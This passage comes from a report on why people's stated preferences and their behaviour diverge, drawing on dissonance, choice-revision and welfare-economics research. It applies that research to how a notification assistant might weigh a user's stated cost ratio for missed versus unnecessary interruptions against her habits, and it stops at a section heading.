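Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that Brehm's design would show a change even if people's preferences stayed the same. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives extra information about what someone liked all along. If someone rates a toaster slightly above a lamp but then picks the lamp, she probably liked the lamp more than her rating suggested. Her next rating of it will probably be higher whether or not choosing had any effect on her. Brehm also excluded 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower,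 although he checked their data and concluded that excluding them couldn't explain his main results.

An experiment with children shows how misleading such data can be. Egan, Santos and Bloom gave four-year-olds a choice between two stickers that they seemed to like equally, then a choice between the rejected sticker and a third that they seemed to like just as much. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. We should expect about 33% even if rejecting a sticker doesn't make children like it less, provided that each child had a fixed order of preference that the first ratings missed. Call the chosen sticker A, the rejected one B and the third C. Three stickers can be ranked in six ways, and choosing A over B rules out three of them. B beats C in only one of the remaining three.

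Chen and Risen then measured the problem directly. In their first experiment, 80 people ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had initially ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose before the second ranking and half after it. The table shows how many places, on average, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart. In the second experiment, the 100 participants knew they would get the print they picked.

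| Experiment | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Small chance of getting the print | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Certain to get the print | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The last column can't be an effect of choosing, because the prints' ratings had diverged before anyone chose between them. Only the difference between the columns could be such an effect, and it was far from significant in the first experiment and borderline (p = 0.06) in the second, where the choice had real consequences.

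The same problem would affect an assistant that asked the user for her ratio twice. Suppose her settled view is about 4, and her first answer of 9 happened to be high. Her next answer will probably be lower, whatever she did in between. To measure real drift, the assistant could handle all her messages itself in some randomly chosen weeks, then compare her answers after those weeks with her answers after weeks when she made the decisions.

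Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof. They describe hypothetical people who have fixed preferences and satisfy all the proof's assumptions, but whose ratings of the chosen and rejected options can move closer together. They agree with Chen and Risen that the design is flawed. But because the bias doesn't have to favor the theory, they think that decades of results in the same direction are still some evidence for it.

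Newer experiments avoid the flaw. Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe one by Sharot and colleagues, in which people believed they had made choices that the experimenters had fixed in advance. They still gave higher ratings to the options they thought they had chosen. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with corrected designs and 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, with no evidence that publication bias explained it.

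An experiment with real-money gambles gave a different result. Alós-Ferrer and Granic offered people a choice between a lottery and one that was plainly better or plainly worse. By varying the second lottery at random, they could control whether people took the first one without deceiving them. Later, people were almost equally likely to prefer the first lottery to a new one whether they had taken it or turned it down. This counts against the idea that merely choosing something makes people want it more. It is weaker evidence about dissonance, because nobody gives anything up by taking a plainly better lottery, whereas the user gives something up whenever she leaves a message that might be urgent.

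### Does it matter whether the choice was free?

In later versions of Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, people write essays in favor of something they oppose, and researchers vary how free participants feel to refuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated this design with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). In most laboratories, the essay was about raising tuition fees. The researchers told one group to argue for the increase. They asked a second group to do the same, but first said that taking part was completely up to them. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider.

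According to the usual version of the theory, the students who freely argued for higher fees should have changed their minds most. Their support rose by 1.00 points on a 9-point scale, compared with 0.97 among those who had just followed instructions and 0.47 in the third group. So arguing against their own view had a small effect on students, and being free to refuse had no detectable effect. The students who heard that they could refuse did feel freer, rating their freedom to do so at 6.50 on another 9-point scale, compared with 4.44 for those who had just followed instructions.

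Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones objected that 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so even the students who had simply followed instructions may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues, who include several of the replication's leaders, reply that some earlier studies reported the expected effect with even higher ratings in that group. They also reviewed 104 earlier studies, which averaged about 17 people per condition, while detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology would take about 86. The study the replication was based on had only 10 per condition and reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly large.

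The replication doesn't show whether dissonance or something else produced the small remaining effect. Students who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the third group, which Bem's theory wouldn't predict. But among those who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students favored the increase least afterward, which is hard to explain if discomfort changed their minds. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. If that is the main cause, the result may not apply to the user, since leaving a message doesn't require her to think of reasons for it.

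The corrected free-choice studies are therefore the more relevant evidence for a stated cost ratio, and they suggest that it drifts somewhat toward the ratio implied by behavior. None of these experiments measured a cost ratio, so we can't say whether the user's would move from 9 to 8 or from 9 to 3. The assistant also shouldn't assume that her answers are unaffected just because an employer's rule dictated her behavior.

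### Answers that depend on the question

The user may never have had a settled ratio to report. Many psychologists think people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, so different questions can produce different preferences. In experiments published in 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people one gamble with a high chance of a modest prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Most people chose the first, but when they named a selling price for each gamble separately, they set a higher price on the second. The same reversal appeared among casino customers playing for real money. In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott reported it again in a study they had designed to discredit the finding.

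One explanation is contingent weighting, in which the weight people give each feature depends on the kind of answer they are asked for. Naming a price, for example, may draw attention to the size of the prize. By analogy, asking the user how many times worse a miss is may make her think about the worst message she could miss. When a message arrives while she is working, she may think mainly about her work. Her stated ratio would then be higher than her behavioral one, but a different question could reverse the gap. The mock jurors in Dane's study, for instance, treated a wrongful conviction as worse in their verdicts than in either of their stated answers.

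Behavior also depends on the situation. In an experiment by Knetsch and Sinden, half of the people who had to pay $2 to keep a lottery ticket did so, but 76% of those who already had one for free refused to sell it for $2. Across about 200 studies, people typically wanted 2.6 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, with no clear difference between real and hypothetical choices. A user may therefore be reluctant to turn off message alerts that are on by default, and so seem to care a lot about misses, but might not bother to turn the same alerts on if they were off by default.

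If this is the explanation, the assistant shouldn't automatically trust either her words or her habits. It should look for a ratio that stays about the same when it rewords the question or changes the default. If there isn't one, she may have only a range of ratios.

### Rare events and delayed costs

Laidlaw and Russell warn that people judge described and experienced risks differently, which psychologists call the description-experience gap. People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience, partly because small samples often contain no rare events. If 10% of a certain kind of message are urgent, someone who has ignored five of them has a 59% chance of never having missed an urgent one.

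This could make the user more worried about misses when she answers a question than when she is at her desk. Some of the difference would come from a mistaken belief about how often messages are urgent, but she may also misjudge how bad a miss is because she has never experienced one. The gap would reverse if false alarms were the rare and serious error, as with a filter that occasionally blocks a job offer. In either case, she may exaggerate the rare error when asked and neglect it in practice. More experience should narrow the gap, as should a summary of how her past messages turned out.

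The two errors also differ in timing, since an interruption annoys her now and a missed message usually does its harm later. Someone with a self-control problem gives too much weight to immediate harm, by her own standards. To act on a ratio of 1.5 while sincerely believing in 9, the user would have to count later harm at only one-sixth of its size. If she counted it at 70%, she would act on a ratio of 6.3 and stop at about 14%. So a mild self-control problem could explain only a small part of her gap. When acting is tempting and the harm comes later, as with an impulse purchase, the same problem would make her act too readily instead.

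Decisions made in advance can test this explanation. If she asks the assistant in the evening to interrupt her at 10% the next day, but dismisses the same messages when they arrive, immediate annoyance is probably affecting her choices. That is a reason to trust her stated ratio, though not a conclusive one. She may forget in the evening how much an interruption disrupts her concentration, in which case her choices at work reflect that disruption better than her plans do. Her opinion at the end of the day, after she has seen both kinds of loss, might help show which explanation is right.

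### Wanting to look good

People may also give the answer they think others will approve of. A manager might say she always wants to hear from her team, even if she values uninterrupted work more than that suggests. MacCoun suspected that mock jurors who stated strict standards of proof were doing something similar. If so, the stated ratio should overweight whichever error is more respectable to worry about, which in some jobs is the false alarm. A doctor who wants to seem careful with public money may exaggerate how much she dislikes unnecessary tests.

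This kind of gap depends on an audience, so privacy should shrink it. But an audience can distort behavior too. If colleagues can see when she has read their messages, she may reply quickly to seem dedicated, and her habits will then make it look as though she minds missing a message more than she does. Whichever signal she gives in private is more trustworthy. If her employer provides the assistant, though, she may not regard any conversation with it as private.

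| Explanation | Which way the gap should run | What should change it | What to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Shrinks as words move toward behavior | Having an outside excuse, though the replication casts doubt on this | Statements from before the choices |
| Self-perception | Shrinks in the same way, mainly if her views are vague | Reminding her why she made each choice | Earlier statements, or choices she made for good reasons |
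| Constructed preferences | Either way, depending on the question | New wording or defaults | Ratios that survive such changes |
| Description and experience | Words give more weight to the rare error | More experience, or a summary of outcomes | Neither, until she has seen how often each error happens |
| Self-control | Behavior avoids the immediate cost | Deciding in advance | Her words, unless they overlook the immediate cost |
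| Looking good | Words lean toward the respectable worry | Privacy | Whatever she says or does in private |

If the gap narrows over several months, the assistant can learn from which side moved. If the user's stated ratio falls from 9 to 3 while she keeps stopping at 40%, the cause could be dissonance, self-perception or an unusually high first answer. If she still says 9 but starts stopping at 20%, she may have learned from messages she missed. Several explanations can be true at once. She might have said 9 partly to sound conscientious, left messages because the annoyance was immediate, and later lowered her ratio to justify having left them.

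## What do people do when they are shown the conflict?

Suppose the assistant reminds the user that she called a miss 9 times as bad as a false alarm, then shows her ten messages that she left for later, each of which was 25% likely to be urgent. She might decide that she should have stopped for them, that 9 was too high, or that nothing needs fixing. In the closest experiments, which concern gambles rather than error costs, people learn that their choices break a principle or conflict with one another, and then get a chance to revise.

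### Savage's axiom

In 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, two hypothetical choices. The first was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Savage chose the certain $500,000 in the first case and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Together, these choices violated an axiom of his own theory.

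To see why, imagine 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option Savage takes: $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Tickets 1 to 11 have the same payoffs in both choices. One option pays $500,000 on each of the eleven, while the other pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2.5 million on each of the other ten. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, he should ignore the tickets that pay the same either way, and so choose the same option both times. On reflection he changed his second choice and said he had corrected an error, but Allais thought the original pair was reasonable. The dispute matters for error costs because the threshold rule relies on minimizing expected cost, and anyone who does that obeys the sure-thing principle.

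In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage did. They gave 29 people problems like Allais's, showed them arguments for choosing differently, and let them choose again. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) note in *Reconsidering mistakes* that violations persisted after people had read the case for the principle. But the choices were hypothetical and the sample was very small.

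A later experiment repeated the test with 147 people and real payoffs. At first, 60 of them broke the principle. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of those 60 switched to obeying it. The other 87 read an argument for Allais's side, and 33 of them switched to breaking it, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61. If the experimenters had presented only Savage's argument, most violators would have seemed to be correcting a mistake.

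Before people read the arguments, the violations ran about equally in both directions, but afterward 50 of the 61 followed the pattern Allais had defended. The arguments may have helped people see a preference they already had, or given them a new one.

### When people pick the rule themselves

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had people choose their own principles instead of hearing arguments from an experimenter. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, considered six rules of choice. Selecting a rule meant letting it make a decision for them, possibly for real money, and about 85% of people selected each one. They then made 33 lottery choices designed to produce violations. Wanting to follow a rule evidently didn't help people follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% among those who hadn't, a difference that wasn't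 statistically significant.

In the last stage, people saw each rule they had selected, alongside the choices that broke it. They could change a choice, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't switch between two options because a third disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
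| If you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that both lotteries share, even if it changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Don't switch when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both the rule and the choice, or made new choices that still broke the rule.

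When people did resolve a conflict, they usually kept the rule and gave up the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. But the last rule in the table accounts for 41% of the conflicts, so the overall figures depend heavily on which conflicts the experiment produced. By analogy, the user might readily correct an obvious inconsistency, such as stopping for a message one day and leaving an identical one the next, but not a conflict that takes a formula to explain.

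In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, presenting equivalent decisions in different ways. When a student's answers differed, the researchers pointed this out and let the student reconsider. On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms the researchers tested. But the students hadn't endorsed any rule that they could drop, so they could restore consistency only by changing a choice. We can't tell from their revisions whether they would have dropped a rule instead if they had endorsed one.

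### Going along with any rule

People may revise their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included reversed versions of their rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A." Only about 10% of people selected these. When people's choices broke a reversed rule they had selected, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 20% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 35%. So some of the 47% who changed their choices to fit the sensible rules may also have been following whatever rule they were shown.

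In a follow-up with 500 people online, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the rule about mixing lotteries, which is closely related to Savage's principle. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its reverse at the same rate, so these revisions are poor evidence that people accept the rule. People who did worse on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to change their choices than to drop the rule, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either.

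Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the laboratory data separately for each rule, weighting each person equally regardless of how many violations they had made. People corrected significantly more violations of the sensible rule than of its reverse for only two of the six rules: the one about a third option disappearing and the one about A, B and C. The researchers then tested the first of these online with 451 new participants, who corrected an average of 21% of their violations of the sensible rule and 7% of their violations of the reversed one. The laboratory figures, calculated the same way, were 71% and 17%. The effect is real for that rule, but far smaller than the original experiment suggested.

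One of the other four rules is simple and requires only that people choose the same way when the same pair comes up again, but just 5% of people had selected its reverse, too few for a reliable comparison. The other three involve combined lotteries, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not see why their choices break these rules, even after an explanation. They also suggest that people may simply reject the rule about mixing lotteries. Similarly, a user who leaves the conflict unresolved could be rejecting the formula that connects her ratio to a threshold, or she could have not understood it.

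### Wording, selection and fatigue

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) redesigned the experiment to be less favorable to the rules. They removed the reversed rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better by comparison, and called each rule a "choice assistant" instead of a "decision rule." They chose lotteries where someone might have a reason to break a rule, such as avoiding regret. People also reviewed all their choices, including the ones that followed the rules.

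With these changes, between 40% and 83% of the 237 participants initially selected each of four rules. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and following it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these descriptions were intentional, and 30% were mistakes.

Much of the difference from Nielsen and Rehbeck's result arises because Herweg and colleagues also counted people who never wanted the rule. Such a person has no conflict to resolve, but if she keeps breaking the rule, her violations count as intentional. When Herweg and colleagues included only people who had selected the rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. Most violations of the rule about better chances were then mistakes, and violations of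 the other three rules showed no significant tendency to be either mistaken or intentional. This smaller group is the better comparison for the assistant's user, who has already committed to a ratio.

The experiment can't show how much the wording mattered, because Herweg and colleagues changed several things at once. They did test the lottery format separately, by showing 112 more people the original format. For three of the rules, most violations were still intentional, and nobody broke the fourth.

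Fatigue makes it harder to interpret conflicts that people leave unresolved. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule. They selected more rules, so they faced more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. A user who dismisses an assistant's tenth reminder may just be tired of reminders.

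### Reminding people of their lapses

Psychologists have also used confrontation to change behavior. In hypocrisy induction, people publicly recommend something and then recall times when they failed to do it themselves. The method relies on cognitive dissonance, which people can resolve more easily by behaving differently next time than by taking back what they just said in public.

In an experiment published in 1994 by Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues, students recorded a talk promoting condom use and then recalled times they had not used condoms themselves. They were more likely to buy condoms afterward than students who had done only one of these things. In an earlier experiment, women at a campus swimming pool who urged others to save water and thought about how much they wasted themselves then took shorter showers than a control group. Both experiments measured behavior soon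 after the prompt, so they can't show whether the change lasted.

An assistant that asks a user how bad a miss is, then shows her the urgent messages she ignored, is following nearly the same steps. She might begin stopping at 20% because she has recognized a mistake, or because she is uncomfortable and wants to act consistently with what she just said. If discomfort is the only reason, she may well return to 40% once the conversation fades from memory. The procedure also favors what she says over what she does, because it draws her attention to her lapses but not to the hours of uninterrupted work she gained by ignoring messages.

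### What a control condition must include

The user would revise some choices even if she weren't shown the conflict. According to the curve fitted earlier to her ten decisions, she stops for about 18% of messages that are 25% likely to be urgent. If the assistant shows her ten such messages that she left and asks again, she might choose to stop for about two of them just because her choices are noisy. Both changes would look like corrections, because the assistant showed her only messages she had left.

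The remedy is to have some people choose again without seeing the conflict, and to include choices that were already consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out the consistent choices because they feared that more questions would tire people. An experiment on error costs could include them and have each person review fewer cases.

| Rival explanation | What the experiment needs |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices | A group that chooses again without a reminder, and reviews consistent choices too |
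| Pressure to agree | A group whose choices conflict with a ratio that has no special claim on them |
| One-sided wording | Arguments for the stated ratio for some people, and for the behavioral ratio for others |
| Fatigue | Few conflicts per person, in random order |
| Temporary discomfort | A record of choices several weeks later, without further reminders |

No single comparison is enough. A group that simply chooses again would show how noisy people's choices are, but not how many people would agree with anything the assistant suggested. Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed rules address that problem imperfectly, because the few people who select an absurd rule may differ from everyone else. Assigning the arbitrary ratio at random would avoid this. If 40% of people moved toward their own stated ratio and 30% moved toward an arbitrary one, most of the movement would have little to do with what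 they said.

### Revealing a cost ratio or creating one

Showing the user the conflict is most informative when it gives her a fact she didn't have, such as that a ratio of 9 means stopping at 10%. If she then says she would never want so many interruptions, the assistant learns that her 9 didn't mean what it seemed to mean. She may also reveal a missing cost, for example that she left all ten messages because she was in meetings. That would explain her behavior without changing her stated ratio or her threshold when she is at her desk.

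A revision is weaker evidence when the original choice was a close call. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and that they had changed them all to follow it. That person may have used the rule mainly to break ties. If the user similarly reverses a few difficult decisions, the assistant learns little about how she would decide when she has a clear view.

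If she has no settled ratio, showing her the conflict may create one. She might say that 9 was right after seeing the urgent messages she missed, but that 1.5 was right after seeing the afternoons she would have lost to interruptions. She could be sincere both times, but the assistant would have determined her answer by choosing what to show her.

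## Which asymmetry should an assistant optimize?

Even a complete explanation of why the user's words and habits differ wouldn't tell the assistant which to follow. She says that a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, but she stops her own work only when a message is at least 40% likely to be urgent. A message has just arrived that is 25% likely to be urgent. The assistant could follow her stated ratio, copy her behavior, look for a preference behind both, or try to work out what she would endorse on reflection. Philosophers and economists have defended versions of all four, mostly in debates about weakness of will and how to measure welfare.

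A second case helps separate these answers. The user's father lives alone and wears a sensor that registers jolts. After each jolt, the assistant estimates the probability that he has fallen, and either phones her or stays silent. As with her messages, she gives a ratio of 9, but when she watches the sensor herself, she drives over only when the probability of a fall reaches 40%. Here, though, a missed fall leaves her father on the floor.

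### Doing what she said

When the user says "a miss is nine times as bad," she is reporting her values, and she could be wrong about them. But "Interrupt me for anything above 10%" is an instruction, and she is entitled to give it whether or not it matches her habits. She would have good reason to be annoyed if she told a human secretary to put calls through and he held them back because he had noticed that she often lets the phone ring.

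An instruction also makes clear who is responsible for what. She can check whether the assistant kept to 10%, and if she dislikes the results, she knows what to change. Colleagues who relied on her promise to be reachable can hold her to it. If the threshold came from a curve fitted to her habits, she would struggle to tell a good estimate from a bad one.

Her words may also describe the person she wants to become. The economist Amartya Sen, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), suggested that people can rank their own preference rankings. The user might stop at 40% now but prefer to be someone who stops at 10%. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) similarly distinguishes people's immediate wants from their longer-term commitments to being a certain kind of person. An assistant that learned only from her habits would make it harder for her to change them.

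Many philosophers consider acting against one's own better judgment the clearest example of practical irrationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*. Donald Davidson thought it violates a basic principle of reason, which is to do what one judges best given all the available reasons. If the user's considered view is that a 25% message deserves an interruption, then leaving it is a lapse, and an assistant that copied her behavior would repeat that lapse.

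People say what sounds good, and often can't express their aims in numbers. None of the ten people Ali and colleagues interviewed could say with full confidence how much worse one error was than the other. The user's 9 may just be a loose way of saying that misses are worse, in which case taking it literally would bring interruptions she never meant to ask for. Suppose she gets 100 messages a week that are each 25% likely to be urgent. An assistant with a 10% threshold would interrupt her needlessly 75 times to catch 25 urgent messages. At a ratio of 9, that is well worth it, because missing the 25 would be as bad as 225 false alarms. At a ratio of 1.5, missing them would be only as bad as 37.5 false alarms, so the 75 needless interruptions would outweigh the benefit.

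But the assistant can tell her about the 75 interruptions before she confirms the setting. If she still wants them, it's hard to argue that she doesn't understand what she is asking for. She may want them partly because she likes to think of herself as responsive, but people are allowed to act on that kind of reason. This reply depends on the assistant being able to ask her, and it is much stronger when she has given an instruction than when she once mentioned a ratio.

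### Doing what she does

The user loses nothing by stating a high ratio, but her choices make her lose concentration or miss messages. Her choices can also reflect knowledge she has never put into words. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Emily becomes restless and sad, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to continue. Her talents don't suit chemistry, and the students who thrive in the program are very different from her. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her own judgment but still does what she has most reason to do.

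"An agent's best judgment is just another belief," Arpaly writes. In a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she argues that following one's best judgment can be seriously irrational in cases where defying it would be only trivially irrational. The user may be like Emily. Perhaps she has noticed, without spelling it out, that colleagues phone when something is really urgent and that each interruption ruins the next half hour. She may act on both facts every day but have ignored them when she said 9.

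Traditionalists reply that someone who acts against her own conclusion is reasoning badly, even if things turn out well. They may be right about Emily, but a friend could agree with them and still be glad that she quit. The assistant is in the friend's position because its task is to serve the user well, and a user's faulty reasoning doesn't show that her habit is bad for her.

It is harder to tell whether the user's habit rests on good reasons. Arpaly says that she isn't writing an instruction manual, and that a correct manual could never tell people to act against their best judgment. Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, thinks Arpaly's view still offers some advice. People who feel inclined to act against their considered judgment should consider that they may have good reasons they haven't articulated, and can then revise the judgment. Harman adds that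 instincts can be wrong, and that people should be especially suspicious of an instinct that fits a motive they don't endorse. If the user knows that she tends to avoid difficult colleagues, her habit of leaving their messages deserves less trust.

Critics of revealed preference go further and question what choices can show at all. Sen complained in 1977 that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarize her idea of what should be done and describe her actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool," he wrote (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). The user's 9 might be her idea of what should be done and her 1.5 might describe what she does, but neither has to be what is best for her.

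Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. Beck (2024) explains a common argument against it in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, which is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. For this reason, an assistant can't infer a user's cost ratio from her habits alone.

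An observer may identify someone's preference correctly and still learn little about her welfare. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) summarizes three cases from a book by Hausman in which satisfying a person's preference may not benefit her. She may have false beliefs, she may be knowingly sacrificing her own interests, or her preference may result from a psychological flaw such as inertia or inattention. Inertia is a real worry with messages because leaving one alone requires no action from the user.

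*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a defense of choice that avoids these objections. It suggests that choices should guide a planner because they are choices, whether or not they reflect anything deeper. But this supports following the user's instructions as much as her habits. Setting the assistant's threshold to 10% is also a choice, and it is specifically about what the assistant should do, whereas her choices at her desk are about what she should do herself.

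### Looking for a preference behind both

Many economists who study inconsistent choices assume that people's choices imperfectly reflect their underlying preferences. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) calls the preferences that represent a person's actual interests her normative preferences. It lists five factors that make choices more likely to depart from them: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and consequences spread over time. This report has already raised passive choice, limited experience and delayed harm as possible reasons why the user leaves messages unread, and her normative preference might be to read them.

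Beshears and colleagues also discuss six ways of learning about normative preferences. One is to study active decisions, which people make without a default. The assistant could do this by showing the user a message with two equally easy buttons, "now" and "later". Other methods use people's own reports, the choices they settle on after long experience, or models that estimate preferences and errors together.

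Such models are most useful when nobody can ask the person what she wants. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker that could help a physician choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about health risks, but her answers were inconsistent. The physician would fit her answers to a model in which people give losses extra weight and distort probabilities. The physician would then remove both effects and choose the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model.

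The user's two ratios aren't enough to make a correction like this. Suppose she has a true ratio R, and answering a question multiplies it by s, while sitting at her desk multiplies it by b. Then R × s = 9 and R × b = 1.5. These two equations have three unknowns, and the table shows some of the solutions.

| True ratio | Threshold | What her words do to it | What her habits do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
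| 18 | 5% | Understate it twofold | Understate it twelvefold |
| 9 | 10% | Report it accurately | Understate it sixfold |
| 3.7 | 21% | Overstate it 2.4-fold | Understate it 2.4-fold |
| 1.5 | 40% | Overstate it sixfold | Reflect it accurately |

An assistant that picks 3.7, midway between the user's stated ratio and the ratio her behavior implies, assumes that the two are equally distorted in opposite directions. That assumption could easily be wrong, and the true ratio might not lie between them.

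Most proposals for dealing with inconsistent choices equate welfare with well-being, as Bernheim (2008) notes in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. Bernheim and Rangel instead define welfare by choice, so they don't need a true preference. In their framework, one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If we count both the user's instruction and her decisions at her desk as choices, interrupting her is unambiguously better above 40%, and leaving her alone is unambiguously better below 10%. Between 10% and 40%, where the instruction and her decisions disagree, the framework doesn't rank the two options, but the assistant still has to decide whether to interrupt her for the 25% message.

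An analyst could reach a verdict by discarding some of the user's choices, such as those she made while confused. But Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choices alone can't show which ones to discard. Some people would ignore decisions made in the moment because self-control is weakest then. Others would ignore decisions made in advance because they think people properly appreciate a reward, such as the user's quiet afternoon, only when it is in front of them.

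Sugden and his coauthors doubt that people have a true preference to find. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they decided in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier.

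Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect intelligence, memory and self-control but otherwise resembles an ordinary man, Joe. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake if the cafeteria displays it prominently. SuperReasoner might be too, since having the cake catch his eye isn't a mistake in reasoning. Similarly, a perfect reasoner in the user's place might still think mainly of her colleagues when someone asks about misses, and mainly of her work when she is at her desk. She would realize that ratios of 9 and 1.5 are inconsistent, but she couldn't determine by logic alone which to give up.

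*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that economists can make sense of corrected preferences without imagining a perfect reasoner inside each person. It relies on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how the person reasons). This may make the concept of corrected preferences defensible, but it doesn't identify the user's ratio, because she would be equally consistent using 9, 1.5 or 3.7 everywhere.

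Some choices are clearly mistakes, as Infante and colleagues accept. A customer who picks a more expensive energy tariff for an identical product because the pricing is confusing would presumably rather pay less. The user would make a similar mistake if she set aside messages that were 40% likely to be urgent because she thought they were only 10% likely to be. The assistant could correct that belief without any theory of her true preferences. If it finds no such mistake, its designer may still have to pick a single ratio, but should present it as a design decision, not a discovery about her.

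*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes two principles that economists use to infer normative preferences from people's choices: that these preferences shouldn't depend on context, and that consumers are sovereign. The user's choices do depend on context, so a designer who insists on one ratio everywhere must overrule some of them. Hausman defends correcting preferences for flaws such as inattention, but Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’* that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize.

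### Asking what she would endorse on reflection

The assistant could instead look for a ratio that the user would stand by after thinking it over, even if she doesn't have one yet. Kanwal and Tran argue that people's preferences have several layers, from passing wants to abstract values, and that using technology changes them. An assistant that rarely interrupts the user may get her used to quiet, while one that interrupts her often may make her anxious about missing things. Because assistants will inevitably influence what people want, Kanwal and Tran think alignment should govern that influence, so that changes in a person's values are coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and acceptable to her on reflection.

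This approach can use both her words and her habits without treating either as final. Her 9 may reflect her wish to be a dependable colleague, and her 40% a momentary wish for quiet. But we can't decide by ranking lasting commitments above momentary wants, because quiet also helps her finish her work, and doing her work well may be just as much a part of who she wants to be.

Someone also has to decide what counts as reflection. The user might reach one answer at her desk and another at home, or change her answer depending on which examples the assistant shows her. In the experiments on revised choices, people tended to move toward whichever argument they had just read. Kanwal and Tran themselves emphasize that asking about preferences helps form them. A company that makes money from attention could design a period of reflection that reliably leads users to choose more notifications.

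Emily's case is also awkward for this view, because she regularly reflected on her doctorate and kept reaching the wrong answer by discounting her feelings each time. A defender could say that she would have decided differently if she had reflected properly, but then we need to know what proper reflection is. SuperReasoner also shows that removing every error might not produce a single answer.

The best reply is to rely on the user's actual reflection instead of predicting what an idealized version of her would think. She could choose when to reconsider, see the uninterrupted afternoons as well as the missed messages, and change her mind later. These conditions aren't neutral, but she can object to them more easily than to a prediction about what she would have wanted if she had been wiser.

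### When someone else pays for the miss

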